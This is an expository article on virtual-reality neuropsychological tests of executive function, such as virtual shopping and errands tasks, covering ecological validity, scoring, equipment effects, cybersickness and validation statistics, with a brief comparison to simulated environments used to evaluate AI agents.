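# Virtual-Environment Neuropsychological Tests: Experimental Control, Everyday Realism and Lessons for Testing AI Agents

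## Controlled tests and everyday tasks: what each can show

A neuropsychological test is a standardised task that clinicians score to judge a mental ability, often after a brain injury or illness. Most of these tests need little more than paper, a pencil and a quiet room. Since the 1990s, psychologists have also built virtual tests, in which a person does a task in a computer-generated place such as a shop, kitchen or road. Some run on an ordinary screen and others in a headset. Their designers want a test that resembles daily life but puts every person in the same situation. Engineers who evaluate AI agents (AI models that act over many steps by using tools, software or websites) build artificial websites and simulated customers for much the same reason.

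Much of the demand for lifelike tests comes from a puzzle about executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks, resist distraction and keep to a goal. A cook uses them when leaving a sauce to turn the potatoes and remembering to come back. Psychologists disagree about how many separate abilities the term covers. *Executive Dysfunctions in Schizophrenia* (Tyburski, Mak and colleagues, 2021) cites one analysis of 19 tests in 200 healthy people that found six largely independent factors, and another analysis that found three.

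Some patients with frontal lobe damage pass the standard tests of executive functions but cannot get through a shopping trip. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) described three people with frontal lobe damage. All three scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other frontal lobe tests. Yet all three had severe difficulty fitting several fairly simple, open-ended tasks into 15 to 30 minutes, and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation. They argued that the patients formed an intention but failed to bring it back to mind after a delay, when nothing in front of them prompted it.

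An ordinary test session gives that failure little chance to appear, because the examiner organises much of the work. Antoniak, Clores and colleagues recount in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (2019) that Shallice and Burgess had noticed that standardised tests rarely make people organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or manage competing tasks.

### The Multiple Errands Test

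Shallice and Burgess therefore tested their patients in a local shopping centre. In the original Multiple Errands Test, which Law, Logie and Pearson (2006) describe in *The impact of secondary tasks on multitasking in a virtual environment*, the examiner gives the person a list of errands to do there. Most are easy, such as buying a brown loaf. Others take some thought, such as finding out the name of the coldest place in Britain the day before. While doing the errands, the person must spend as little money as possible, stay inside a set boundary and enter a shop only to buy something.

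The errands are easy individually but hard to schedule, because anyone who does them in the listed order will run out of time walking back and forth. The person has to group errands by place, interrupt one to be somewhere at a fixed time, and then resume it. The test is based on a model by Norman and Shallice, in which routine actions run automatically while a slower supervisory system handles unfamiliar situations. Shopping from a list under unusual rules continually engages the supervisory system.

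The examiner follows at a short distance and writes everything down. Antoniak and colleagues adopted the scoring from earlier versions, which adds one point for each errand omitted, errand partly done or rule broken, so higher scores mean worse performance. If the person asks for help, the examiner gives one of two set replies, "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best." In the original study the three patients broke more rules and worked less efficiently than nine people without brain injury.

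*Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (Alderman, Burgess and colleagues, 2003) provides stronger support than a case report on three patients. The researchers gave an easier version of the test to the wider range of neurological patients whom clinicians usually see, and to 46 healthy people for comparison. Performance on the errands distinguished patients from healthy people even after the researchers allowed for differences in general cognitive ability. Many patients passed the traditional tests but failed the errands, and this pattern was strongly associated with executive problems that others had observed in their everyday lives. Some patients failed by breaking rules and others by leaving tasks undone, and each kind of failure was associated with different symptoms at home.

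### Why the errands are hard to standardise

Shops differ, so nearly every hospital or town that wants the test has to write its own version, and nobody can be sure that two versions are equally hard. Antoniak and colleagues tried to solve this with 12 tasks and nine rules that would work in any large department store. Many stores have no postal counter, so they replaced the usual task of posting a letter with returning an item to customer service, and buying a stamp with buying a toothbrush. The store must still sell cards and magazines, accept immediate returns and have at least two specialist counters with fixed opening hours. Two raters who followed 14 healthy volunteers agreed closely on most scores (0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though not on how often people used strategies. Seven of the volunteers had visited the store before, which presumably helps in finding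 the greetings cards, and the scoring cannot correct for this.

*The potential of function-led virtual environments for ecologically valid measures* (Parsons, Carlew and colleagues, 2015) also lists practical burdens. The test takes a lot of time, patients need transport, local businesses have to consent, and a version that suits one clinic may not suit another. The examiner also can't control what happens in the shop. The bakery may sell out of brown loaves, or an assistant may walk one patient to the right shelf, so two patients with the same list may not face the same task.

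People with serious psychiatric, behavioural or mobility problems may be unable to do the errands in a shopping centre, and they are often the ones whose ability to live independently is most in doubt. Law and colleagues note that patients in earlier work became distressed or behaved inappropriately in public during the errands.

### The dispute over control and realism

Experimental psychologists had already debated whether to study behaviour in controlled or everyday settings. In *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* (2015), the neuropsychologist Thomas Parsons traces the debate to 1978, when Ulric Neisser opened the first international conference on practical aspects of memory. Neisser complained that cognitive psychologists' findings failed to generalise beyond the laboratory because their experiments used artificial settings and measures with few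 counterparts in everyday life. Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder answered in 1989 that research in everyday settings lacks the experimental control that scientific progress depends on. *American Psychologist* devoted a special issue to the debate in 1991.

If a patient returns from the errands without the bread, the examiner cannot tell whether the patient lost track of the plan, misread the list, panicked in the crowd or failed to find the bakery. A laboratory task rules out most of these explanations, but what it measures may have little to do with shopping. Antoniak and colleagues see the errands as a way for a clinician to observe and count the effects of poor executive functions on behaviour, not as a measure of executive functions as such.

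As brain scanners took over much of the work of locating damage, neuropsychologists increasingly had to explain how a patient would cope in daily life. Many did so with older tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the Stroop test. In the first, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must notice from the feedback when the rule has changed. In the second, the person names the ink colour of a printed word, such as "red" in blue ink, and must resist reading the word. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures*, argued that such tests had entered the clinic almost by coincidence, from research frameworks that psychologists had since abandoned.

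Writers on neuropsychological testing distinguish construct-driven tests from function-led tests. Designers of a construct-driven test try to isolate a single mental ability, such as inhibition. Designers of a function-led test start with an everyday activity, such as shopping, and accept that it draws on several abilities at once. Parsons illustrates the gap between the two with a driving example. A neuropsychologist might predict from a driver's poor Stroop score that, if the light turns red when the driver is already partway through a junction, the driver will be unable to resist braking. The prediction could be right, but it assumes that stopping oneself from saying a word and stopping oneself from pressing the brake are the same skill.

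### The argument for virtual environments

Parsons proposes that a virtual environment can supply both control and realism. The software presents everyone with the same shelves, prices and interruptions at the same moments, while each person carries out a recognisable activity over many steps. The computer records each response and its timing, whereas an examiner in a real shop takes notes by hand. Virtual testing also requires no travel to a shop or permission from the shopkeeper. Several research groups have therefore built virtual versions of the errands test.

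In *Ecological Validity in Virtual Reality-Based Neuropsychological Assessment* (2015), Parsons writes that a virtual task should correspond to the relevant parts of the real activity and suit the people who perform it. The research problem should have practical consequences, and the outcome measures should bear on that problem. Putting an old test into a new setting does not meet these conditions. Parsons and colleagues sharply criticize virtual tests that amount to a card-sorting task with a virtual background.

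The claim about control is easier to accept than the claim about realism, since it follows more or less from how software works. Antoniak and colleagues object that people perform differently in virtual and real worlds, although they grant that recent headsets do better, at least for navigation. They also value the real shop for its novelty and unpredictability, which they consider necessary for seeing how executive problems affect daily life. If they are right, a designer who removes these for the sake of control also removes some of what the clinician wanted to observe. A designer can script the same surprise for everyone, such as a ringing phone, but only a comparison can show whether it taxes people as a real one does.

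### Two meanings of ecological validity

Supporters of lifelike tests usually say these tests have ecological validity, a term with two distinct senses that Michael Franzen and Karen Wilhelm named in 1996. Verisimilitude is the degree to which a test resembles daily tasks. A virtual supermarket with a list, a budget and a till has high verisimilitude. Veridicality is the degree to which test scores relate to daily functioning. Even a paper puzzle would have it if the people who did badly were also the people who forgot to pay their bills.

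Researchers can check veridicality with data, but verisimilitude, as Tyburski and colleagues point out, has no empirical indicator of its own and depends on judgement. Sometimes the people who sit the test make that judgement. In *Validation of the Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL)* (Kourtesis, Collina and colleagues, 2020), 41 participants rated the headset tasks as closer to real life than the paper ones. Their ratings are evidence of resemblance, but they don't show whether the tasks predict everyday functioning. Confusing the two is common enough to have prompted a systematic review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), which warns that researchers sometimes treat a test's likeness to daily life as proof that it predicts daily life.

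Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, directly tested the assumption. They gave 93 adults aged 60 to 85 the Modified Six Elements Test, a paper test related to the Multiple Errands Test. Participants have ten minutes for six small tasks, which is too little to finish them, and must attempt part of each without doing two of the same type in a row. They also took four traditional timed tests from the D-KEFS battery. The researchers then assessed daily activities using a questionnaire, practical laboratory tasks such as making change, and three weeks of tasks at home.

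The traditional tests predicted all three. The lifelike test predicted only the tasks at home, and it added nothing to that prediction once the researchers accounted for the traditional scores. The volunteers were healthy and fairly high-functioning, so the result does not overturn what Alderman and colleagues saw in neurological patients. It does show that a test modelled on daily life can predict daily life less well than a test that looks nothing like it. Tyburski and colleagues, reviewing tests for people with schizophrenia, likewise judged lifelike and virtual tests higher than traditional ones on verisimilitude but about equal on veridicality.

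### Checking a score against something else

To measure veridicality, a researcher compares test scores with an outside measure, called a criterion. For a virtual shopping test, the criterion might be the number of errors the same person makes in a real shop. The choice of criterion matters because a test can agree well with one and badly with another.

Types of validity also differ in when the measures are taken. Concurrent validity is agreement between a test and another measure taken at about the same time. For example, Antoniak and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.87 between scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a ten-minute screening test, and scores on another brief screening test. Predictive validity is agreement between a test score and an outcome measured later, such as a planning score and missed doses of medicine over the following year. The study by Suchy and colleagues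 includes both, since the questionnaire was part of the first visit and the home tasks came in the weeks after it.

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r. For two sets of scores x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The correlation of 0.87 above accounts for about 76% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only 25% and one of 0.3 for only 9%.

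An unreliable test also limits how high r is likely to go, because scores that shift a lot between sittings cannot closely track anything else. In the standard theory of test scores, the maximum r, even with a flawless criterion, is the square root of the test's reliability, which researchers often estimate by correlating scores from two sittings. Suchy and colleagues cite earlier reliability estimates of 0.43 to 0.48 for the Modified Six Elements Test and 0.90 for their set of traditional tests, which give maximums of roughly 0.66 to 0.69 and 0.95. The lifelike test may have done worse in their study partly because its scores run only from zero to six and are inconsistent between sittings.

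### Right order, wrong values

Scores in a simulation can correlate highly with scores on the real task and still differ from them by a large amount. A simulation has absolute validity if it gives the same numerical values as the real task, so a person who makes five errors in the real shop also makes five in the virtual one. It has relative validity if it ranks people in the same order or shows effects in the same direction. For example, if background noise adds errors in the real shop, it also adds errors in the virtual shop, though perhaps more or fewer. The same distinction applies to driving simulators, where the values may be speeds.

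Here are invented scores for five people who run the same errands in both places.

| Person | Errors in the real shop | Errors in the virtual shop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Dev | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Ella | 12 | 17 | +5 |

The virtual shop ranks all five correctly, with r = 61 / √(66 × 58), or about 0.99, and r² of about 0.97. Yet every virtual score is too high, by five errors on average. The correlation does not reflect this because adding the same number to every score leaves r unchanged.

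Whether the error matters depends on how the test is used. A researcher who wants to know which of the five copes best can rely on the virtual shop. But if a clinic recommends help at home for anyone who makes more than six errors, it would recommend help for only Dev and Ella based on the real shop, and for all five based on the virtual shop.

Subtracting five from each virtual score corrects the results here, and the clinic would again pick out Dev and Ella. But finding that difference of five required testing the same people in a real shop. The correction also assumes that the gap is similar for everyone. If people who seldom use a computer made ten extra errors on the screen and everyone else made two, subtracting five would give the wrong scores for both groups, and the ranking could be wrong too.

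## How virtual tests are built and scored, and how the equipment affects scores

People who seldom use a computer may lose points on a test set in a virtual shop for reasons unrelated to planning or memory. How many points they lose depends on the test's design and on the equipment they have to hold or wear.

Designers of construct-driven tests usually put an existing laboratory task in a virtual scene. Parsons and colleagues describe an early virtual test that turned the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test into a building. To reach the exit, the person had to choose the right door out of each room by the shape, colour or number of its portholes, and the rule changed after a fixed number of correct choices, as it does with the cards. Patients did worse than healthy people on both versions, but scores on the two were only weakly related. Parsons and colleagues suspect that having to navigate the building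 confounded the results. A later version removed the walking. On a virtual beach, the person delivers frisbees, drinks, ice lollies and beach balls to umbrellas, and hears "That's it" or "That's not what I want" after each delivery.

Burgess and colleagues recommended designing function-led tests by working backwards from an everyday activity to the sequence of actions that produces it, and looking for points where illness could disrupt that sequence. In a virtual supermarket built this way, the difficulty comes from the shopping rather than from a hidden sorting rule.

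### The virtual classroom

In *A Review of Virtual Classroom Environments for Neuropsychological Assessment*, Parsons, Carlew and Rizzo describe a construct-driven test first aimed at children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It is a version of the continuous performance test, in which a person watches a stream of symbols for a particular target. This version is immersive, meaning that a headset surrounds the person with the scene.

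The child sits at a virtual desk near the middle of a classroom, with a view of a teacher, other pupils, a window and a blackboard. Instructions come through speakers. The child must click a mouse whenever an X follows an A, as quickly and accurately as possible, and must not click for anything else. Letters then appear one after another on the blackboard. If they are B, A, X, C, X, the child should click once, at the first X. Missing it is an omission error, and clicking at the second X is a commission error. Researchers usually take omissions as a sign of inattention and commissions as a sign of hyperactivity.

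Meanwhile, a school bus drives past the window, a book drops to the floor, children pass notes and the principal walks in. Some distractions are only sounds, such as a cough or a voice on the intercom. The designers fix the letters, the distractions and the timing of both, and the child decides only when to click and where to look. A researcher can also switch the distractions off.

The computer records every click, and trackers on the head, arms and legs can record movement. An observer in a real classroom might see a child turn towards a passing bus, but these records can also show whether the child missed a target letter during that turn. The child might have missed that letter anyway, so comparing the child's error rates with and without distractions is more informative than looking at a single miss.

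In one trial, ten children with ADHD made more errors of both kinds, moved more and were more affected by the distractions than ten typically developing children. In another study, the virtual classroom separated 19 adolescent boys with ADHD from 16 adolescents without it better than an ordinary continuous performance test did. Both studies used small groups whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. A difference between group averages does not show that the test can help a clinician with a doubtful case.

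In their review of function-led tests, Parsons and colleagues place virtual classrooms among the construct-driven tests. This makes sense because the child is surrounded by school distractions but does a simple attention task, such as watching for an X, instead of schoolwork. A child who can do this while a bus goes by may still be unable to follow a maths lesson.

### The Virtual Action Planning Supermarket

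Designers of function-led tests often use supermarkets because shopping takes planning and matters for living independently. *Ecologically valid virtual reality-based technologies for assessment and rehabilitation*, a review of virtual tests and treatments for people with brain injury, covers 11 supermarket studies. Four used the Virtual Action Planning Supermarket (VAP-S). This test is non-immersive, so the person sees the shop on an ordinary screen and uses a mouse and keyboard.

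*Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions* (Borgnis, Baglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a session in a virtual shop. After a practice task, the person enters the shop behind a trolley and steers with the arrow keys. A list of seven products stays on the right of the screen, and packs of bottles obstruct some aisles. When the person clicks on a product from the list, it moves into the trolley. Any other product stays on the shelf, and the computer records a mistake. The person then has to find a checkout with a cashier, click to put the products on the conveyor belt, click on a purse to pay, and leave with the trolley. Completing the task takes twelve correct actions.

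The shopper is free to choose the route, the order of the products and when to stop and think, but the software handles part of the task. In *A Virtual Reality Platform for Evaluating Deficits in Executive Functions*, a study that used the supermarket with deaf and hard of hearing children, each product disappears from the displayed list once the child picks it up. In a real shop, the child would have to remember or check what was already in the trolley. A real shopper can also put the wrong jam in the trolley without noticing. These conveniences make the test easier to use, but they prevent some of the mistakes a clinician would want to see.

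The software calculates eight measures from the recorded positions, times and actions: distance walked, total time, products bought, correct actions, incorrect actions, number of pauses, total length of pauses, and time to pay. An examiner working by hand could count the products but would struggle to measure the distance or catch every pause. The software can also draw the shopper's route on a map of the shop with a red point at each pause, as in *Improvement of Navigation and Representation in Virtual Reality after Prism Adaptation*. Another virtual supermarket, in *Computerized-assisted technology of virtual reality on memory in people with Williams syndrome*, logged the shopper's position every two seconds.

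None of this explains why a person paused. Someone who stands still for 20 seconds may be planning an efficient route or may have forgotten what to do next. Designers sometimes build debatable assumptions about good performance into the scoring. In *A virtual shopping test for realistic assessment of cognitive function*, people buy four items, and the most efficient performance involves never checking the list or turning back, even though checking the list is a sensible habit for anyone with a poor memory.

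A newer version, VAP-S 2, gives 21 measures, including collisions. *Executive functions in post-traumatic stress disorder* (Safi, Jahjah and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 26 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 40 healthy people. Those with PTSD shopped less efficiently, acted more impulsively and used fewer strategies. But they were almost ten years older on average, and only 15% had an academic education, compared with 70% of the healthy group. The researchers tested them in a psychiatric department and the healthy group at home. The comparison of supermarket scores did not adjust for these differences, so part of the gap may reflect age, education or less practice with computers. VAP-S 2 also plays background noises at random, which slightly reduces the control that virtual tests are supposed to provide.

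Other designers control the interruptions more tightly. In the Virtual Environment Grocery Store, which Borgnis and colleagues also describe, the shopper hands a prescription to a virtual pharmacist and receives a number. While shopping, the person has to ignore other numbers and announcements on the loudspeaker and return to the pharmacy on hearing their own number. The researcher can make this harder by adding music, ringing phones, crying children and more customers.

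### The Virtual Multiple Errands Test

The Virtual Multiple Errands Test keeps more of the original errands test, including the examiner. Two research groups built versions of it. In one, a camera tracks the person's arms as the person reaches to touch the products. In the other, the person moves through the shop with a joypad.

The joypad version begins in a smaller supermarket, where the person practises for a few minutes or until the controls are familiar. The examiner then hands over a shopping list, a map, a sheet of information about the shop, a pen, a wristwatch and the instructions, which the examiner also reads aloud. The person has to buy six products, ask the examiner about one of them, write down the purchases five minutes after starting, and answer questions at the end, such as when the shop closes. The person must also follow eight rules, which include not going down the same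 aisle twice, not buying more than two products from one category, and not talking to the examiner unless a task requires it.

The designers determine the shop, the tasks and the rules, and the person being tested chooses the route and the strategy. The examiner times the session, takes notes and rates the performance on five scales.

| Scale | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Task failures | 11 | 33 |
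| Inefficiencies | 32 | 8 |
| Use of strategies | 13 | 52 |
| Rule breaks | 32 | 8 |
| Misunderstood instructions | 6 | 3 |

For rule breaks, the examiner scores each of the eight rules 4 if the person never broke it, 3 if they broke it once, 2 if they broke it more than once and 1 if they always broke it. Someone who breaks one rule once and keeps the rest scores 7 × 4 + 3 = 31. High scores are good on some scales and bad on others, so adding the five scores would be meaningless.

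Raters seem to agree fairly well. Two researchers scored videos of 11 healthy people in one check, and seven scored videos of two healthy people in another. Borgnis and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 out of 1. Patients may be harder to rate because they break more rules.

Agreement about a video does not show whether the same person would get a similar score next week. Borgnis and colleagues summarise the evidence for 30 virtual tests, but list retest reliability for only one, a virtual version of the Color Trails Test, and usability results for four. Without retest results, a weak correlation between a test and everyday functioning is hard to interpret, because low reliability alone could cause it.

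### The Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab

The Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL) is an immersive sequence of daily tasks. *How immersive virtual reality methods may meet the criteria* (Kourtesis and MacPherson, 2021) describes its 22 scenes, which take about 70 minutes. Nine are tutorials, and the other thirteen form a continuous story.

The person first learns to move around and handle objects. The story starts with a list of things to remember, a shopping list and an itinerary to plan. After a cooking tutorial, the person makes breakfast, which requires multitasking, and has to remember to take medicine. The person then has to collect items from the living room, take a chocolate pie out of the oven and telephone Rose at a set time. On the road, the person looks for posters on both sides, and at the supermarket has to recognise the products from the earlier list. Later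 tasks include collecting a carrot cake, returning a red book to the library, listening for sounds along the road and giving a spare set of keys to Alex.

Many of these tasks test prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Some are cued by an event, such as arriving home, and others by the time. The delays range from short to long, so the person may have to keep an intention in mind through several unrelated scenes. The patients Shallice and Burgess studied had trouble doing this. The software scores each task and writes the results to a text file, so no examiner has to count or time anything.

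VR-EAL takes its tasks from daily life, as function-led tests do, but its designers matched each scene to one or two abilities, such as visual attention for the posters, and fixed the order of the scenes. This makes a low score easier to interpret than poor performance on a supermarket task. People also have less to organise than in the errands test, because the story largely determines what they do next. In 2021 Kourtesis and MacPherson had not yet given VR-EAL to any clinical group.

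### Controllers, keyboards and practice with computers

In a virtual shop, clicking replaces reaching, gripping and lifting, and some people find clicking harder than others do. Kourtesis, Lizarraga and MacPherson (2025), in *Immersive virtual reality assessments of working memory and psychomotor skills*, gave 66 adults aged 18 to 45 the same three tests on a computer and in a headset. The participants recalled sequences of digits, reproduced the order in which squares or cubes changed colour, and reacted to targets as fast as they could.

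Digit scores were almost the same in both formats, and spatial sequence scores were higher on the computer by less than one point out of 20. Reaction times differed much more. On average, people took 0.27 seconds to press a key when the target changed, but 0.48 seconds to touch a cube in the headset. When they had to respond to one of four targets, the averages were 0.42 and 0.56 seconds. Slower times in the headset are expected, since a hand has to travel further to a cube than a finger does to a key. The formats also ranked people differently on simple reaction time, with a correlation of only 0.36, or about 13% shared variation.

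The researchers argue that the headset is fairer to people with little experience of technology. Gaming experience, computing experience and age together accounted for 27% of the variation in choice reaction time on the computer, but none of them improved the prediction of choice reaction time in the headset. The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Gaming experience correlated at −0.36 with choice reaction time on the computer and −0.22 in the headset, a gap that chance could easily produce with 66 people. The gap for computing experience was wider, at −0.40 and −0.14. But gaming experience predicted backward recall of the spatial sequences about equally well in both formats. The participants were also fairly young and used to computers, so the results may not apply to people in their seventies who have never used a controller.

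*Assessing goal-directed behavior in virtual reality with the neuropsychological task EPELI* (Seesjärvi, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared headset and flat-screen versions of EPELI. In this task, a child does household chores from memory in a virtual home while keeping track of time and ignoring distractions. In the headset version, the child sits on a revolving chair and picks up objects by pointing a ray at them. To see a clock, the child raises or tilts the hand controller (*A naturalistic virtual reality task reveals difficulties in time-based prospective memory*).

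Seventy-two children aged 9 to 13 did both the headset and flat-screen versions, and the researchers varied which came first. Scores on the two versions correlated, but the children did slightly better on the flat screen in total score, efficiency and remembering chores that were due at a set time. They checked the clock more often on the flat screen, which may explain their better scores on the timed chores. Most of them still preferred the headset and rated its virtual home as more realistic.

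The input device also matters in tests that use a headset. Chirico, Giovannetti and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Reality for the Assessment of Everyday Cognitive Functions in Older Adults*, asked a 91-year-old woman with no experience of virtual reality to make toast and coffee three times. She did it once with real objects, once with hand-held controllers and once with a headset sensor that tracked her bare hands. To grip a virtual object, she pulled a trigger on the controller or, with the sensor, pinched her thumb and finger together.

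| | Real objects | Controllers | Hand sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 109 | 204 | 166 |
| Clumsy errors | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Slight slips, such as reaching for the wrong object | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Overall score out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stress index from a wristband | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Her usability rating out of 100 | – | 62.5 | 50 |

She got full marks each time, and her only overt error was failing to stir the virtual coffee. But she took almost twice as long with the controllers as with real objects, so scoring her on speed rather than completed steps would have made her look impaired. Neither device was clearly better. She preferred the controllers but relied heavily on her right hand with them, whereas she used both hands more naturally with the sensor. She used the controllers first and the sensor last of the three attempts, which complicates the comparison. Chirico and colleagues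 also cite a study of eight people aged 30 to 40 who found controllers steadier, more accurate and easier to learn than the sensor.

A device can also cause scoring errors unrelated to the person's skill. A computer can log movements that an observer would miss, but it can also log ordinary movements as mistakes. In *The role of sense of presence in expressing cognitive abilities*, Palombi, Galli and colleagues (2023) gave the breakfast task to 16 adults aged 20 to 80. The software detected completed steps and outright errors well, but it was too sensitive to hand movements to count slight slips accurately. Its counts of slips in the headset had no significant correlation with any other measure in the study.

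### Motion sickness

Virtual environments can cause nausea, dizziness and eyestrain, known as cybersickness. Seesjärvi and colleagues note that it may arise when the movement people see conflicts with how their bodies are moving, as when someone sitting still seems to glide down a virtual aisle.

Cybersickness may lower a participant's score well before they ask to stop. The review *Immersive Virtual Reality–Based Methods for Assessing Executive Functioning* (Kirkham, Kooijman and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people who reported more nausea tended to respond more slowly (a correlation of 0.5). In another study, sickness correlated at −0.32 with accuracy on a working memory task. These correlations do not prove that sickness caused the poor performance, but they are a good reason to measure sickness. Only four of the 19 headset studies in the review did so, and readers of the other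 15 cannot tell whether a low scorer planned badly or felt ill.

*Immersive Virtual Reality Methods in Cognitive Neuroscience and Neuropsychology* (Kourtesis, 2020) pooled 44 headset studies and found significantly less sickness and marginally fewer drop-outs with newer headsets. The studies that used commercial versions of the newer headsets with natural hand movements had no sickness or drop-outs.

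Despite that finding, some tasks may cause discomfort. In *Desktop VR Is Better Than Non-ambulatory HMD VR for Spatial Learning*, people explored a virtual environment either on a desktop screen or in a headset without walking. Sickness scores averaged 1.67 in the headset and 1.11 on the desktop. The headset group explored for an average of 11.4 of the 15 minutes allowed, and the desktop group for 14.5. This gave the headset group about three minutes less to learn the layout, which could lower their memory scores even if their memories were just as good.

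Recruitment can also make a test look more comfortable than it is. Palombi and colleagues found no significant sickness in their 16 adults, but as a reasonable precaution they had excluded anyone with a history of motion sickness from virtual reality, television or similar devices. Their result therefore does not show how many patients in an ordinary clinic could finish the test.

### The feeling of being there

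Evidence is mixed on whether presence, the illusion of being in a virtual place despite knowing otherwise, improves performance. Designers often defend headsets on the grounds that they increase presence, arguing plausibly that people who feel they are in a kitchen will behave as they do in a real one. Palombi and colleagues cite a study in which people who felt more present changed a virtual wheel faster, and others that found little or no relation between presence and performance. Seesjärvi and colleagues describe an experiment in which students using a virtual science laboratory felt more present in a headset than at a flat screen, but learned less. Recordings of their brain activity also suggested a heavier mental load in the headset.

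Palombi and colleagues found that presence did not predict scores on the breakfast task. But among people who felt more present, errors in the virtual kitchen were more closely related to scores on a paper test of visual search speed. A similar pattern for visual memory was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that presence helps people express their abilities in a virtual task. If so, scores might reflect ability less well in people who never feel present. But the study had only 16 participants, which is too few for this kind of analysis, and the result needs repeating in a much larger group.

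### Remedies and what they cost

Practice is the most common remedy. In *Virtual Action Planning in Parkinson's Disease*, five patients and five healthy volunteers had two sessions to get used to the software and the shop before the real test, which had no time limit. Borgnis and colleagues report that 21 healthy people found the Virtual Multiple Errands Test easy enough to use, but that good training beforehand was crucial for the study's three patients with Parkinson's disease.

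Too much practice can spoil a test of executive functions, because these abilities matter most when a situation is unfamiliar. This may have happened with EPELI, where parents' ratings of everyday executive problems correlated with the children's efficiency in the first session but not in the second, whichever version came first. Seesjärvi and colleagues therefore question how stable such correlations are. Another possible explanation is that the second session no longer required much planning. Designers can reduce the risk by teaching the controls with tasks that do not appear in the test. The 91-year-old woman, by contrast, practised toasting bread and spreading jelly before being tested on both.

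Scoring dexterity separately helps distinguish trouble with movement from trouble with planning or attention. Chirico and colleagues counted an error as clumsy if the person did the right step but had trouble with the movement, so a slipping coffee jar did not count as a failure of planning. Kourtesis and colleagues used eye-tracking in the headset to split choice reaction time into the time people took to look at the target, about 0.29 seconds, and the time they took to reach it, about 0.23 seconds. A person with a stiff arm and a person with poor attention might have the same total time but would differ on these two parts.

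A clinic without eye-tracking could time each person on a task that needs the controller but almost no planning, and subtract that time from their time on the main test. Suppose one person takes 300 seconds in the virtual shop and 120 seconds to pick up a few objects in plain view, while another takes 240 and 40 seconds. The second person finished the shopping sooner, but the first has the better adjusted time, 180 seconds compared with 200. This method assumes that awkward controls only add time. If they also distract the first person from the shopping list, the adjusted time still makes that person's planning look worse than it is.

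Shorter sessions limit fatigue and sickness. Kourtesis asked 40 adults aged 28 to 43 to use three virtual environments until they felt weary or uncomfortable. He concluded that a session should last no longer than 55 to 70 minutes, even with good software and users who know the system. VR-EAL takes around 70 minutes, the top of that range, and older patients may tire sooner. But a shorter test contains fewer tasks, which tends to make its scores less reliable, and it gives people less time to forget what they intended to do.

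Another option is to use a flat screen instead of a headset, which costs less, avoids much of the sickness and can make testing at home practical. Half of the children in the EPELI study did the flat-screen version at home with a parent supervising, and they performed no differently from those in the laboratory. VR-EAL, by contrast, requires a headset, a powerful computer, about five square metres of floor and a trained person to supervise. But flat-screen tests usually use a mouse and keyboard, which may give practised computer users an advantage.

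*Head-mounted display versus computer monitor for visual attention screening* cites two studies in which headsets measured visual attention as reliably as a standard monitor. Those studies used simple attention tasks, however, not simulations of everyday activities. In a longer everyday task, a headset makes the scene more convincing and lets people turn their heads and reach for things, but it also gives them more equipment to master. It may exclude people who feel sick or cannot manage the controls, and some of them will be the frail or ill patients whose daily functioning most concerns the clinician. A clinic could offer those patients the same test on a flat screen, but it would need separate norms for each display, because the headset reaction times that Kourtesis and colleagues recorded in healthy young adults would be slow for a keyboard test.

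## Studies comparing virtual tests with paper tests

Researchers usually validate a virtual test by giving the same people established tests and correlating the scores. This checks concurrent validity and is relatively easy, because participants don't have to visit a shop or answer questions a year later. For memory alone, *Systematic review of memory assessment in virtual reality* covers 24 studies that compared virtual tests with traditional ones.

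### The pooled correlation

*Concurrent Validity of Virtual Reality-Based Assessment of Executive Function* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2024) is a meta-analysis of nine studies with 615 participants in total. Sample sizes ranged from 11 to 121. Some participants were healthy, and others had conditions such as Parkinson's disease, ADHD, cancer or a mood disorder.

The sampling error of a correlation depends on its size, so the researchers first converted each r to a quantity called Fisher's z, which behaves better when averaged:

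z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The pooled z was 0.454. Reversing the formula turns it back into a correlation:

r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) = (2.479 − 1) / (2.479 + 1) ≈ 0.43

Squaring 0.43 gives about 0.18, so scores on the virtual and established tests shared about 18% of their variation. The other 82% includes measurement error, skill with the equipment and any abilities that only one of the tests draws on. An earlier meta-analysis, which Lee, Kim and Park cite, also found moderate correlations but treated executive functions as a single ability. The newer one gives separate results for three abilities, converted here from z to r:

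| Ability | Studies | Pooled z | r | 95% confidence interval for r | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive functions overall | 9 | 0.454 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.55 | 18% |
| Attention | 5 | 0.618 | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.77 | 30% |
| Cognitive flexibility | 5 | 0.498 | 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.63 | 21% |
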